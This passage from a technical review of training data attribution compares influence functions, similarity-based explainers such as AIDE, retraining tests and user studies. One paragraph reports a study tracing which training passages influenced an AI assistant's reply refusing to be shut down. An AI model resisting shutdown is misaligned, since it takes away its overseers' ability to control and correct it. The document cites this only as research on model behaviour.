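Barshan and colleagues argue for suppression using a network that predicts the language of a surname. It correctly classifies "Vasyukov" as Russian. The most influential training examples are Russian names that the network misclassifies as Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Nasikan. They are influential because training on them pushes the network strongly towards "Russian", but that would make them influential for almost any Russian name. Relative influence returns Gasyukov, Tsayukov and other names ending in "kov", which give a user some idea of the pattern the network has learned.

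One might worry that such examples are merely similar and had little effect on the prediction. Barshan and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, they removed the top-ranked training example, trained the model again and measured the changes:

| Removed example chosen by | Increase in loss on the test digit | Change in losses across the training set |
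|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.0106 | 0.879 |
| Relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.080 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.044 |

The example from relative influence had about four fifths of the effect on the test digit, but less than a tenth of the effect on the model as a whole. The method is designed to do this, and the result is evidence against the view that relative influence sacrifices faithfulness for resemblance. However, the standard errors in the first column are between 0.002 and 0.003, too large to rank the three explainers with confidence, and the result may not hold for deep networks.

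In a deep network, the outcome also depends on damping, the constant that implementations usually add to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows that with heavy damping the Hessian has almost no effect on the ranking, and relative influence ranks examples almost exactly as gradient cosine does. Two studies of "relative influence" that use different damping may therefore be testing rather different explainers.

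The main reply to Barshan and colleagues is that an ambiguous case may need an ambiguous example. Nematov and colleagues describe a message in the spam data that jokes about a future full of old ladies with tattoos. It advertises nothing, but it is labelled spam and the model also classifies it as spam. A typical spam message, such as an advert for a free holiday, would not explain that. Other jokes and aphorisms in the training data do, because they are also labelled spam, and a user who sees them can guess that whoever labelled the messages treated such jokes as spam. These examples are class outliers by any reasonable definition, and an explainer that screened out outliers would hide the best explanation.

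This is a good argument against banning outliers, though it rests on a few hand-picked cases. The other jokes resemble the tattoo joke and would probably score well, so the argument doesn't count against the relevance score. An outlier scores lower only when it doesn't resemble the explanandum, which suggests filtering examples by similarity instead of loss. AIDE does roughly this by weighing similarity to the explanandum alongside influence.

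## Can a similar example be the wrong explanation?

The training examples most similar to an input are often not the most influential, so AIDE has reason to weigh both similarity and influence. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on sentences from Wikipedia and picked 50 facts that it had learned. When they removed every training example annotated as stating one of these facts and retrained the model, its accuracy on the facts fell by 9 percentage points. When they instead removed the same number of examples with the highest estimated influence, accuracy fell by 46 points.

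### Resemblance without effect, and effect without resemblance

Suppose an image classifier is trained to tell wolves from huskies, and nearly every wolf in the training data stands in snow. The model learns to associate snow with wolves, so it labels a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf". As an explanation, the explainer returns a training photograph of a wolf on grass, with the same pose and markings as the husky. A similarity function that gives most weight to the animal, as DreamSim tends to, will give this explanation a high score. But a wolf on grass can't have caused the model to associate snow with wolves. If anything, it weakened that association, and without it the model might have been even more confident in the wrong label. A developer who trusts the explanation may conclude that the model confuses the animals' faces and collect more portraits of huskies, when the problem is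 that the training data have too few huskies in snow and too few wolves elsewhere.

Another training photograph might show a snowfield with the wolf as a small grey shape near the horizon. So little of the wolf is visible that the model probably learned to label the photograph from the snow. The photograph may have contributed a lot to the mistake, but it would get a low similarity score because it looks nothing like a close-up of a husky.

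The model's own embedding might put the husky and the snowfield close together, because both contain the feature the model uses. That is a good reason to compute the score in that embedding too, but doing so doesn't always help. Yu and colleagues taught the language model Qwen3.5-4B made-up functions that each return a constant value. Only the documents about a function could have taught the model its value. For each of these documents, they added a decoy in the same format as the test question but about a different function. When they ranked the documents by the similarity of the model's hidden states, the decoys ranked above the true sources in practically every comparison.

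### The score as a target

The nearest neighbours under sim get the highest possible relevance score, and if sim uses an independent encoder, an explainer can find them without using the model. Suppose a second classifier, trained on the same photographs, relies on ear shape and also mistakes the husky for a wolf. A nearest-neighbour explainer would show the same photographs for both models and get the top score both times, although the models made the mistake for different reasons. The model randomisation test would detect this flaw, but the relevance score can't.

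Searching the model's own embedding makes the examples depend on the model, but it doesn't connect them with training. If the explainer searched a new collection of similar photographs that the model never trained on, the nearest neighbours would probably score about as well as those from the training set, even though none of the new photographs could have affected the prediction.

The problem gets worse when developers tune an explainer to raise its score. Suppose their explainer ranks each training example z by

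α · sim(t, z) + (1 − α) · inf(t, z)

where inf(t, z) is the estimated influence of z on the explanandum t, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 1, influence drops out and the explainer becomes a nearest-neighbour search. No other weight can give a higher relevance score, so developers who choose α by that score will end up ignoring influence, however accurate the estimates are.

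Using similarity only as a threshold would be safer. The explainer could discard every example with a similarity below, say, 0.6 and rank the rest by influence, so that similarity beyond the threshold wouldn't improve an example's rank. The developers would still need to know whether their influence estimates are accurate.

### Testing for effect by retraining

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting a training example, retraining the model and measuring how the prediction changes. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for tracing predictions to training data, evaluates methods by the correlation between the changes they predict and the actual changes. The test takes one training run per deleted example. For handwritten digits, the library includes 5,000 retrained models for each of two simple model types.

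Cost is not the only difficulty. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) notes that the random noise between training runs often overshadows the effect of a single example. One can average it out, but only slowly. If the model's output has a standard deviation of σ across runs, and we compare R runs that include the example with R independent runs that leave it out, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

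σ √(2/R)

With σ = 0.10 and a true effect of 0.01, 800 runs on each side only reduce the standard error to 0.005, half the effect.

*LoRIF* (2026) reduces the noise by giving the runs it compares the same starting parameters and order of examples. Even so, testing 50 training examples on GPT2-small, a tiny language model by current standards, took 2,550 training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a leave-one-out correlation close to 0 for a small network, but found a real signal when they averaged over a very large number of runs. A low correlation may therefore reflect noise in the test more than a fault in the explainer.

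Removing several examples at once produces a larger effect, and it deals with duplicates because all the copies can be deleted together. The companion site to the VXAI review by DFKI describes two tests of this kind. Guo and colleagues (2020) remove the examples in an explanation, retrain, and measure the change in loss on the explanandum. Krishnan and Wu (2017) keep those examples and randomly flip the labels of all the others, to see whether the prediction stays the same. The second test is hard for a short explanation to pass, because a model trained on three correct labels and thousands of random ones is unlikely to learn anything sensible.

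Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels to choose which training images to remove. For about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the training set) was enough to make the prediction wrong, as was relabelling only 35. Removing an image takes away its support for the correct prediction, whereas relabelling it also trains the model towards a wrong answer. Relabelling is therefore the more sensitive test, but it measures the effect of adding a false example as well as losing a true one. At the speed Ilyas and colleagues report, training the 300,000 networks used to choose the images would take about a week on a machine with eight A100 processors.

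The linear datamodelling score (LDS) tests a method's estimates for the whole training set. Researchers draw many random subsets S of the training data, all of the same size, and train several models on each. Let G(S) be the sum of the method's scores for the examples in S, and F(S) the average output for the explanandum across models trained on S. Then

LDS = average over explananda of corr(rank G(S), rank F(S))

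where the correlation runs over the subsets. The LDS is thus the rank correlation between the outputs that a method predicts for different training subsets and the outputs that retrained models actually give.

Noise lowers this correlation even for a perfect method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the formula for an ordinary correlation, which was always close to the rank correlation in their tests:

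measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Here R is the number of models per subset, and λ is the variance between models trained on the same subset divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. The estimated λ is 3.43 for an image network on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for a language model on QNLI, a question-answering dataset. With the usual five models per subset, a perfect method would therefore score only 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but 0.98 on QNLI. A score of 0.40 on CIFAR-10 thus reflects about the same accuracy as a score of 0.51 on QNLI.

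Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating λ from as few as two models per subset. They can reproduce the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs. An evaluation with 100 subsets would then need 100 to 250 runs instead of 500, which is still far too many for a large language model.

The LDS also tests more than an explanation needs. Because it adds up the scores of all the examples in a subset, one very wrong score can ruin the result, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out. A user who sees three examples only needs those three to be right, so removing them and retraining the model tests the explanation more directly.

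### Which passages taught a language model a fact?

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples from which a language model learned a fact. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences and selected facts that it got wrong before fine-tuning but right after it. They counted the sentences that state a fact as its true sources.

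In one comparison, BM25 found true sources better than TracIn or a search by hidden-state similarity did. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight, and it doesn't use the language model. Each method was scored by its mean reciprocal rank. A method gets 1 for a query if its top result is a true source, 1/2 if the first true source comes second, and so on, and these scores are averaged over queries. BM25 scored 0.78, hidden-state similarity 0.64 and TracIn at best 0.62.

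The benchmark favoured BM25. Its queries shared many words with the sources, and mT5 may already have partly learned some of the facts, which would leave little for a gradient method to trace. Akyürek and colleagues therefore made a second dataset of invented entities, each with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". On this dataset, TracIn scored 1.00, hidden-state similarity nearly 1.00 and BM25 0.88. *FASTTRACK* (2024) likewise found that BM25 did much worse after paraphrasing.

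A bigger problem is that the benchmark assumes that the sentences stating a fact are the ones that taught it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the two things separately. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages of web text and developed TrackStar, a refined version of gradient cosine. To measure effect, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the answer. They ran the comparison on Wikipedia sentences and on the model's own training text:

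| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia: reciprocal rank | Wikipedia: change in probability | Training text: reciprocal rank | Training text: change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Annotators | – | +0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but an extra training step on TrackStar's passages had more than twice as much effect on the model. TrackStar's passages even had more effect than the annotated sources. However, this test favours gradient methods, because the similarity of two gradients estimates the effect of one small training step. The effect of an extra step at the end of training may also differ from the effect the passage had when the model first trained on it.

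A dissimilar example can be a surprising cause or simply an error, and it is hard to tell which by reading it. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", and the top passage from TrackStar was about a different man called Alemayehu. That passage is a plausible influence, since the model may have guessed from the name. When the model answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learned where Munich is so early that the gradients at the end of training no longer reveal the source.

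How influential training examples resemble a model's output can also change with the model's size. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) searched for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages shared a theme with the reply but few words. They included a scene in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay and another about a man close to death in the desert. A relevance score based on word overlap would therefore probably favour the smaller model's explanation. Grosse and colleagues caution that influence functions match the results of retraining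 poorly and that they could search only part of the training text.

Newer benchmarks make word overlap less useful and check the results by retraining. *DATE-LM* trains models on false facts made by swapping names, such as "Canada" for "Italy", and asks which training examples led to a false answer. The test questions were ones to which the model consistently gave the planted answer. After removing the ten top-ranked examples for each name and retraining, the benchmark measures how often the model still gives it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

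| Ranking function | Share of sources in the top 50 | False answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.626 | 1.0% |

Hidden-state similarity and gradient cosine found the same share of the sources, but removing the examples that gradient cosine selected nearly eliminated the false answers, while removing those selected by hidden-state similarity did not. But for the smaller Pythia 1B, the two rates of false answers were close, at 13.3% and 12.7%. The comparison has no control that removes random examples, so retraining alone may explain some of the decline.

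Yu and colleagues (2026) partly explain why gradient methods have performed poorly. The gradient of the usual loss, −log p, contains the factor 1 − p, so a word that the model predicts with a probability p of 0.99 contributes very little to the gradient, even if it is the word that states the fact. Using −log[p/(1 − p)] as the loss removes this factor. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring words or word pieces, so that the rest of the text could not outweigh them.

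They tried this on EK-FAC, an approximation of influence functions that is practical for large models. On the made-up functions with decoys, the average share of true sources it ranked at the top rose from 0.06 to 1.00, compared with 0.96 for BM25. On a harder task with made-up rules for sorting objects, the share rose only from 0.19 to 0.55, while BM25 scored 1.00.

The retraining experiment, however, gave a very different picture of BM25. Yu and colleagues used the Wikipedia data from the 2022 benchmark and removed 11,522 training examples each time, which is the number annotated as stating one of the 50 facts. TRAK is another influence method, which compresses the gradients to save memory:

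| Removed examples chosen by | Share of annotated examples removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts | Drop on related facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| TRAK, original | 13% | 8 points | 4.2 points |
| TRAK, new loss | 24% | 40 points | 11.7 points |
| EK-FAC, original | 17% | 30 points | 10.9 points |
| EK-FAC, new loss and top ten | 28% | 46 points | 13.9 points |

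The top two rows are each based on only three retrained models, with standard errors of 3 and 5 points, but the gap to EK-FAC is much too large for that to matter. The last column gives the drop on other facts of the same type, such as other people's birthplaces. This drop suggests that many of the influential examples taught the model how to answer a type of question rather than a particular fact. The model could also have recovered some facts without the annotated sentences, either because it had partly learned them in its original training or because it could infer them. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of inferring that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu.

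None of these studies reports a relevance score. But a sentence about the right person and place would almost certainly resemble the question more than a sentence about somebody else. The annotated examples would therefore probably score higher than those from EK-FAC, even though, on this evidence, they have a smaller effect.

### The case for similarity

One reply is that users often want to know whether a prediction is right, not only how the model made it. A similar training example with a reliable label, like the holiday message, is evidence about the correct answer whether or not it affected the prediction. Measuring plausibility is therefore worthwhile when users want to check a prediction. A sentence about a stranger's birthplace would be little help with that, even if it influenced the model.

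We also can't simply replace similarity with estimated influence, because the estimates are unreliable. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates them, and that more of it comes from the random starting parameters than from the random batches. Changing the loss and the way the scores were added up took EK-FAC from almost complete failure to a perfect result on the same task. A user looking at its examples would have had no easy way to know which version to believe.

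Similarity is also much faster to compute. Yu and colleagues needed 39 hours per model on one A100 processor to run EK-FAC on 5,000 documents. For 500 documents, EK-FAC took about three to five hours, hidden-state similarity two or three minutes, and BM25 a few seconds.

The gap between similarity and effect may also narrow as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that passages from TrackStar were more likely to state the fact in question when the model was larger or had trained for longer, but the gap was still wide in their largest model. That model is small by today's standards, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on current frontier models.

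These are good arguments for showing similar examples, but not for presenting them as causes of the prediction. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research showing that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. A convincing photograph of a wolf could therefore increase trust in a classifier that only detects snow. If there is no evidence that the examples influenced the prediction, it would be more honest to label them "similar cases" than "why the model decided this".

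## What does average similarity miss about a set of examples?

People read the examples in an explanation together, but the relevance score is an average of each example's separate score. Suppose the spam filter's training data contain three copies of the holiday message, and the explainer shows all three to explain the verdict on the cruise message. The score is the same as for one copy, although the user learns nothing from the other two. Replacing those two with another kind of advert and a friend's genuine message about a cruise would probably lower the score, but the user could then see how varied the spam is and what a harmless message on the same subject looks like.

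### Two explanations with the same average

Suppose the case being explained has the loss gradient (1, 1). A repetitive explanation contains two examples with the gradient (1, 0), and a varied one contains examples with the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each example's gradient is at 45° to (1, 1), so both explanations have an average cosine similarity of 0.71.

We can approximate (1, 1) by a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The repetitive explanation can only give (1, 0), which misses the target by (0, 1), a squared error of 1. The varied one can give (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

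Schoenegger and Roth base their selection relevance score on this idea in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*. Write g for the gradient of the case, gᵢ for the gradients of the chosen examples and wᵢ for their weights. The score is

𝔼[‖g‖²] / 𝔼[‖g − Σ wᵢ gᵢ‖²]

where the averages run over the cases being explained. The selection relevance score is thus the squared length of the gradient to be explained, divided by the squared error of the reconstruction. Since (1, 1) has a squared length of 2, the repetitive explanation scores 2/1 = 2 and the varied one scores 2/0.5 = 4. Schoenegger and Roth convert scores to decibels by taking ten times the logarithm to base 10, which gives about 3 and 6. A score of 0 decibels is no better than using no examples at all and guessing a gradient of zero.

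Because the weights must add up to 1, the score also depends on the lengths of the gradients. A single example with the gradient (10, 10) points in the same direction as the target, (1, 1), so its cosine similarity is 1. But it misses the target by (9, 9), a squared error of 162, so it scores 2/162, or −19 decibels.

### When top-ranked examples do worse than random ones

Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned three small language models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) on Tülu 3, a collection of instructions and answers. To explain 1,000 test cases, they then ranked a pool of about 86,600 training examples with three methods. These were DataInf, which approximates influence functions; LESS, which compares gradients; and BM25, which compares words.

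From each ranking they chose 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples in several ways. The usual way is to take the top of the list. Their own strategy starts from the top 100 and looks for a small set S that covers them well, as measured by

F(S) = Σ maxⱼ sim(i, j)

where i runs over the 100 examples and j over those in S. Each of the 100 counts only through its most similar counterpart in S, so adding a second copy of an example leaves F unchanged. A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls how much coverage counts against the original ranking. These are the average scores for ten examples, in decibels:

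| Examples chosen | DataInf | LESS | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential (for BM25, most word overlap) | −22.9 | −22.3 | 22.2 |
| Ranking and coverage (λ = 0.5) | −20.3 | −20.2 | 30.0 |
| Coverage alone (λ = 1) | −19.5 | −19.3 | 15.5 |
| Random | −2.6 | −2.6 | −2.6 |
| Least influential (for BM25, least word overlap) | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

With both gradient methods, the most influential examples did far worse than random ones. The most helpful and most harmful examples also did far worse, at about −22 decibels. Coverage improved the results by two or three decibels, a small gain compared with the gap to random selection.

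The size of that gap suggests a problem with the gradients' lengths. If all gradients were equally long, a weighted average could never be longer than the target. The error could be at most twice the target's length, and the score could not fall below 1/4, or −6 decibels. A score of −22.9 means the squared error is nearly 200 times the target's squared length, so at least some of the chosen gradients must be much longer than the target. This is odd because Schoenegger and Roth removed the effect of length when they ranked the pool. They do not identify the cause.

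Length also casts doubt on the success of the least influential examples. At −0.14 decibels, their squared error is 3% larger than if they had guessed zero, so they reconstruct essentially nothing. A user who asks why the model gave an answer would hardly want the ten examples that had least to do with it. Schoenegger and Roth nevertheless consider it desirable that these examples score higher, because removing them is the least likely to change the model's answer.

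The BM25 scores are surprisingly high. At 22.2 decibels, the squared error is only 0.6% of the target's squared length. Ten training examples are unlikely to reconstruct a gradient with thousands of entries that well unless some of them nearly duplicate the test case. The scores could be this high because the training data contain many prompts written from the same template.

Schoenegger and Roth tested the score by training each model for one more step on the chosen examples and checking whether its original answer became more probable than after a step on random examples. The correlation between this gain and the selection relevance score was only 0.09 across all selections, but 0.58 among those that scored above 0 decibels. They take the higher correlation as evidence that a sufficiently high score is informative.

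Splitting the selections by ranking method weakens that conclusion. Above 0 decibels, the correlation for BM25 was between 0.48 and 0.53, depending on the model. For DataInf it ranged from −0.06 to −0.42, and for LESS from −0.06 to −0.38. So when a gradient method picked the examples, a higher score went with slightly or moderately less support for the answer. The pooled figure is therefore poor evidence that the score works for influence-based explanations, which it was meant to improve.

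Schoenegger and Roth designed the score for examples that support the prediction, so it can detect repetition but is not meant for judging contrasting examples. They also stress that a high score does not establish faithfulness. The experiments used only the gradients of small matrices added for fine-tuning, and no users judged the explanations.

### Redundant and complementary pairs

Adding up influence estimates causes a similar problem. Two near copies may each look influential, but training on both has about the same effect as training on one. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the sum with a term for each pair of examples. For logistic regression with two classes, the term for examples a and b is proportional to

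(pₐ − yₐ)(p_b − y_b) ⟨xₐ, x_b⟩

where y is an example's label (0 or 1), p is the predicted probability of label 1, and ⟨xₐ, x_b⟩ measures how similar the inputs are. If the term is positive, the examples are redundant: adding both lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. If it is negative, they are complementary and lower it by more.

A model might assign spam probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 to two messages whose similarity is 1. If both are labeled "spam", the term is (−0.3)(−0.4) = 0.12. If only the first is, the term is (−0.3)(0.6) = −0.18. In general, similar examples are redundant if their labels match and complementary if their labels differ. The relevance score doesn't depend on labels, so it is the same in both cases.

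The theorem is about what a model learns, but the reasoning also makes sense for a reader. Two similar messages with different labels narrow down where the boundary between the labels lies, while the second of two similar messages with the same label adds little.

Redundancy can matter a lot in practice. In experiments with small models, Heo and colleagues found that the examples with the highest individual influence came from only a few classes and were worse to train on than a random selection. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that greedy selection by influence can fail even in linear regression, though recalculating the influences after each pick partly solves the problem. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deleting influential examples or doubling their weight often affected a language model no more than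 doing the same to random ones, and redundancy may be part of the reason.

### Trading influence for diversity

Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, choose a set of examples S by maximising

total influence of S + γ × diversity of S

where diversity falls as the examples become more similar to one another, and γ sets how much it counts. For a network that classifies pictures of clothing, they gave up 10% of the influence and gained 50% in diversity. The method does not exclude outliers. If the most influential examples are outliers, it will simply choose a varied set of them.

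They also ran two small studies with 20 people each. In one, participants rated the clothing network's trustworthiness at 4.1 out of 5 after seeing the diverse examples and 2.6 after seeing the most influential ones. The higher rating isn't clearly a success, because both sets came from the same network. When asked which method best explained a misclassified picture, half preferred DIVINE, 30% preferred relative influence and 20% preferred influence functions. One participant pointed out that the diverse examples might conflict with each other.

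The other study tested understanding more directly. Participants saw a few points on a grid, coloured by predicted class, and drew the line they thought separated the classes. The cosine similarity between their line and the true boundary averaged 0.99 with ten diverse points and 0.39 with the ten most influential points, which tended to lie in one region. The difference is large, but a straight line in two dimensions is much easier to learn from examples than the behaviour of an image classifier.

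### AIDE's four groups

DIVINE's formula considers neither labels nor similarity to the case being explained. AIDE, which Nematov and colleagues built on influence functions, considers both. It first sorts the training examples into four groups:

| | Same label as the prediction | Different label |
|---|---|---|
| Positive influence | Support | Support by contrast |
| Negative influence | Oppose by contrast | Oppose |

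For the cruise message, "support" might contain other prize messages labelled as spam, and "oppose" might contain a real travel offer labelled as not spam. "Support by contrast" might contain ordinary messages that help the model tell spam from everything else. "Oppose by contrast" contains spam that makes the cruise message look less like spam by comparison.

The groups AIDE shows depend on the purpose of the explanation. For a prediction that seems correct, it shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous prediction, it shows "support" and "oppose" so that the user can compare the case for each label. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

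Within each group, AIDE discards the examples whose influence isn't unusually strong. From the rest, it builds a set S of k examples one at a time, trying to maximise

Σ (α |inf(t, z)| + β sim(t, z)) + γ D(S)

where the sum runs over the examples z in S, and D(S) is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of examples in S. Nematov and colleagues set α to 0.2, β to 0.8 and γ to 0.5.

Suppose AIDE has to choose two examples from three messages with equal influence. Two of the messages are identical, and each has a similarity of 0.9 to the case. The third has a similarity of 0.6 to the case and 0.3 to either copy. Without the influence term, the two copies score 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.44. One copy and the third message score 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.55, so AIDE picks that pair. Its relevance score is 0.75, lower than the 0.90 the two copies would have scored.

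Diversity counts for much less in longer lists, because each example adds its own similarity while D(S) is counted only once. In the two-message set, replacing a copy with the different message is worthwhile even if it lowers similarity to the case by up to 0.44. In a set of ten copies, the same replacement changes only 9 of the 45 pairs, and is worthwhile only if it lowers similarity by less than 0.09. This may be why Nematov and colleagues found that the exact value of γ mattered little as long as it wasn't zero. They also added a separate threshold to stop AIDE from picking nearly identical examples.

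Schoenegger and Roth adapted AIDE to language models, leaving out the parts that need class labels, but it improved little on the plain ranking. With ten examples ranked by DataInf, AIDE scored −20.7 decibels and the plain ranking scored −22.9. DIVINE did somewhat better at −17.3, but was still far behind random selection.

### How well AIDE did

In the experiment with planted spam rules, Nematov and colleagues measured what share of the examples in AIDE's "support" group followed the rule and what share of those in its "oppose" group broke it. For influence functions, they used the examples with the most positive and the most negative influence:

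| Rule | AIDE: followers | AIDE: breakers | Influence functions: followers | Influence functions: breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French messages | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Short questions | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Four digits in a row | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

AIDE's average of 0.89 is higher than the 0.80 for influence functions, mostly because AIDE scored much higher on short questions. But it had two advantages that have little to do with faithfulness. All the examples that follow the rule have the same label, and AIDE's "support" group contains only examples with the predicted label, whereas the list from influence functions can contain both labels. AIDE also selects examples partly for their similarity to the case, and short questions or French messages may well resemble one another in the embedding. Testing AIDE without the similarity term would show how much of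 the improvement came from similarity.

The paper's continuity test measures whether similar cases get similar explanations. AIDE did about as well on it as relative influence and better than the other explainers. Part of this result, too, follows from AIDE's design, because AIDE favours near neighbours and similar messages share many of them.

Nematov and colleagues remark that AIDE's similarity measure did not always reflect how close two images really were. They say that they therefore gave influence more weight for images, although they also report using α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 in every experiment. The relevance scores for the dog and fish photographs also rest on the cosine similarity of embeddings. If those embeddings were the same or similar, some differences between explainers may reflect flaws in the measure.

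Nematov and colleagues then showed AIDE's explanations to 33 unpaid volunteers, from master's students to professors. Each volunteer judged explanations of a correct, a wrong and an ambiguous prediction. According to the paper's detailed counts, 31 agreed that the explanation helped them understand the correct prediction, 26 the wrong one and 24 the ambiguous one. All but one agreed that the contrast between groups improved their understanding. The volunteers found the "support" group the most useful, and between 60% and 80% found the opposing groups useful, depending on the group, the task and their expertise.

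The study didn't compare AIDE with another method because Nematov and colleagues feared that participants would guess which one the researchers favoured, since AIDE shows four groups of examples and other methods show one. They acknowledge that a separate control group would have avoided this, but say they had too few participants. The results are encouraging, but people often agree that an explanation is helpful, and we can't tell whether they would have said the same about three nearest neighbours.

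### When a contrasting example explains more

In one of AIDE's explanations, the contrast between examples suggests why a classifier mistook a photograph of a fish for a dog. The dogs in the "support" group appear with people, and so do the fish in the "oppose" group, but the fish in the "support by contrast" group do not. A user can guess from this that the classifier associates people with dogs. Nematov and colleagues looked at other photographs of fish that the classifier had mistaken for dogs and found people in those too.

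No single photograph would have been enough, because the user has to compare the groups. Swapping the photographs of fish without people for more photographs of dogs beside their owners might leave the relevance score unchanged or even raise it, but the user could no longer tell whether the classifier was responding to the people or to something else in the pictures.

*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that contrast can also help people spot mistakes. The study's 60 participants saw a photograph of a bird, the species a classifier had predicted and five training images, and had to accept or reject the prediction. They were right 54.6% of the time when all five images came from the predicted species, and 64.6% of the time when the images came from the five most probable species, one from each.

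Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to misleading resemblance. A photograph of a tern may seem to match the training images of one species very well until the user sees another species that matches better. In an earlier study they cite, people who saw only images from the predicted class accepted wrong predictions 81.5% of the time.

This is a problem for how AIDE matches groups to purposes. Users who want to check a prediction don't yet know whether it is correct, and if they assume it is, AIDE will hide the opposing examples that might change their minds. It would be safer to show at least one opposing example by default.

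Contrasting examples aren't always useful. A user would learn very little from a picture of a ship about why a classifier chose "cat" over "dog". The useful contrasts are close to the case being explained but have a different label, like the pairs that Heo and colleagues call complementary. Such examples can have high relevance scores, so the average doesn't necessarily penalise contrast, but it doesn't reward an explainer for providing it either.

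### Is a high score for AIDE circular?

AIDE gives most of its weight to similarity, so it would probably do well on a relevance score that used the same embedding. That result would be partly circular, for the same reason that a nearest-neighbour explainer always gets the highest score under its own similarity function.

Measuring the relevance of AIDE's examples by similarity would not be entirely circular, because AIDE can choose only from examples with strong influence. Suppose 40 of 4,000 training messages pass that filter and have the right label and sign for the "support" group. If AIDE's three examples have an average similarity of 0.74 to the case, at least some strongly influential messages resemble the case, which is useful to know because it need not be true. But the score depends heavily on which 40 messages were available, so it is a poor measure of how well AIDE chose among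 them.

One could compare AIDE's average similarity with that of other ways of choosing three messages from the same 40. If random choices average 0.50 and the three nearest neighbours average 0.80, AIDE's choices are 0.06 less similar on average than the nearest neighbours, in return for more influence and diversity. Repeating the comparison with an independent embedding would show whether the resemblance depends on the embedding AIDE used. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the extra influence and diversity help the user, which none of these similarities can measure.

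## Do people find high-scoring examples relevant and useful?

People can judge a model's predictions better with examples that are less similar to the case being explained. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, gave 98 people either the nearest neighbours of an image or more typical members of the class that a network had predicted. Those who saw the typical examples judged the network's predictions more accurately, although they didn't rate the examples as more helpful or the network as more trustworthy.

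Studies therefore need to measure three outcomes separately: whether people see the examples as similar to the case, whether they like or trust the explanation, and whether they make better judgements about the model. A relevance score is most directly a proxy for perceived similarity. Most of the evidence on whether it also tracks trust or good judgement is indirect.

### Typical examples against nearest neighbours

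Ford and Keane used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. Participants saw 36 images, each with three training images from the predicted class, and had to say whether the prediction was correct. The network had misclassified half of the 36 images.

To find typical examples, Ford and Keane first built a prototype of each class by taking the median of every pixel across its training images. They then picked the training images that were closest to the prototype in the regions that mattered most for recognising the class. They measured the distances below on a sample of 100 images:

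| | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the explanandum | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the class prototype | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| Predictions that people judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| How correct people rated wrong predictions (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Time per image | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

A relevance score based on this distance would rank the less useful explainer first, probably because a misclassified digit tends to have odd-looking neighbours. If the network classifies a badly written 4 as a 5, the nearest 5s are badly written too, so the mistake looks reasonable, whereas neatly written 5s make the mismatch obvious.

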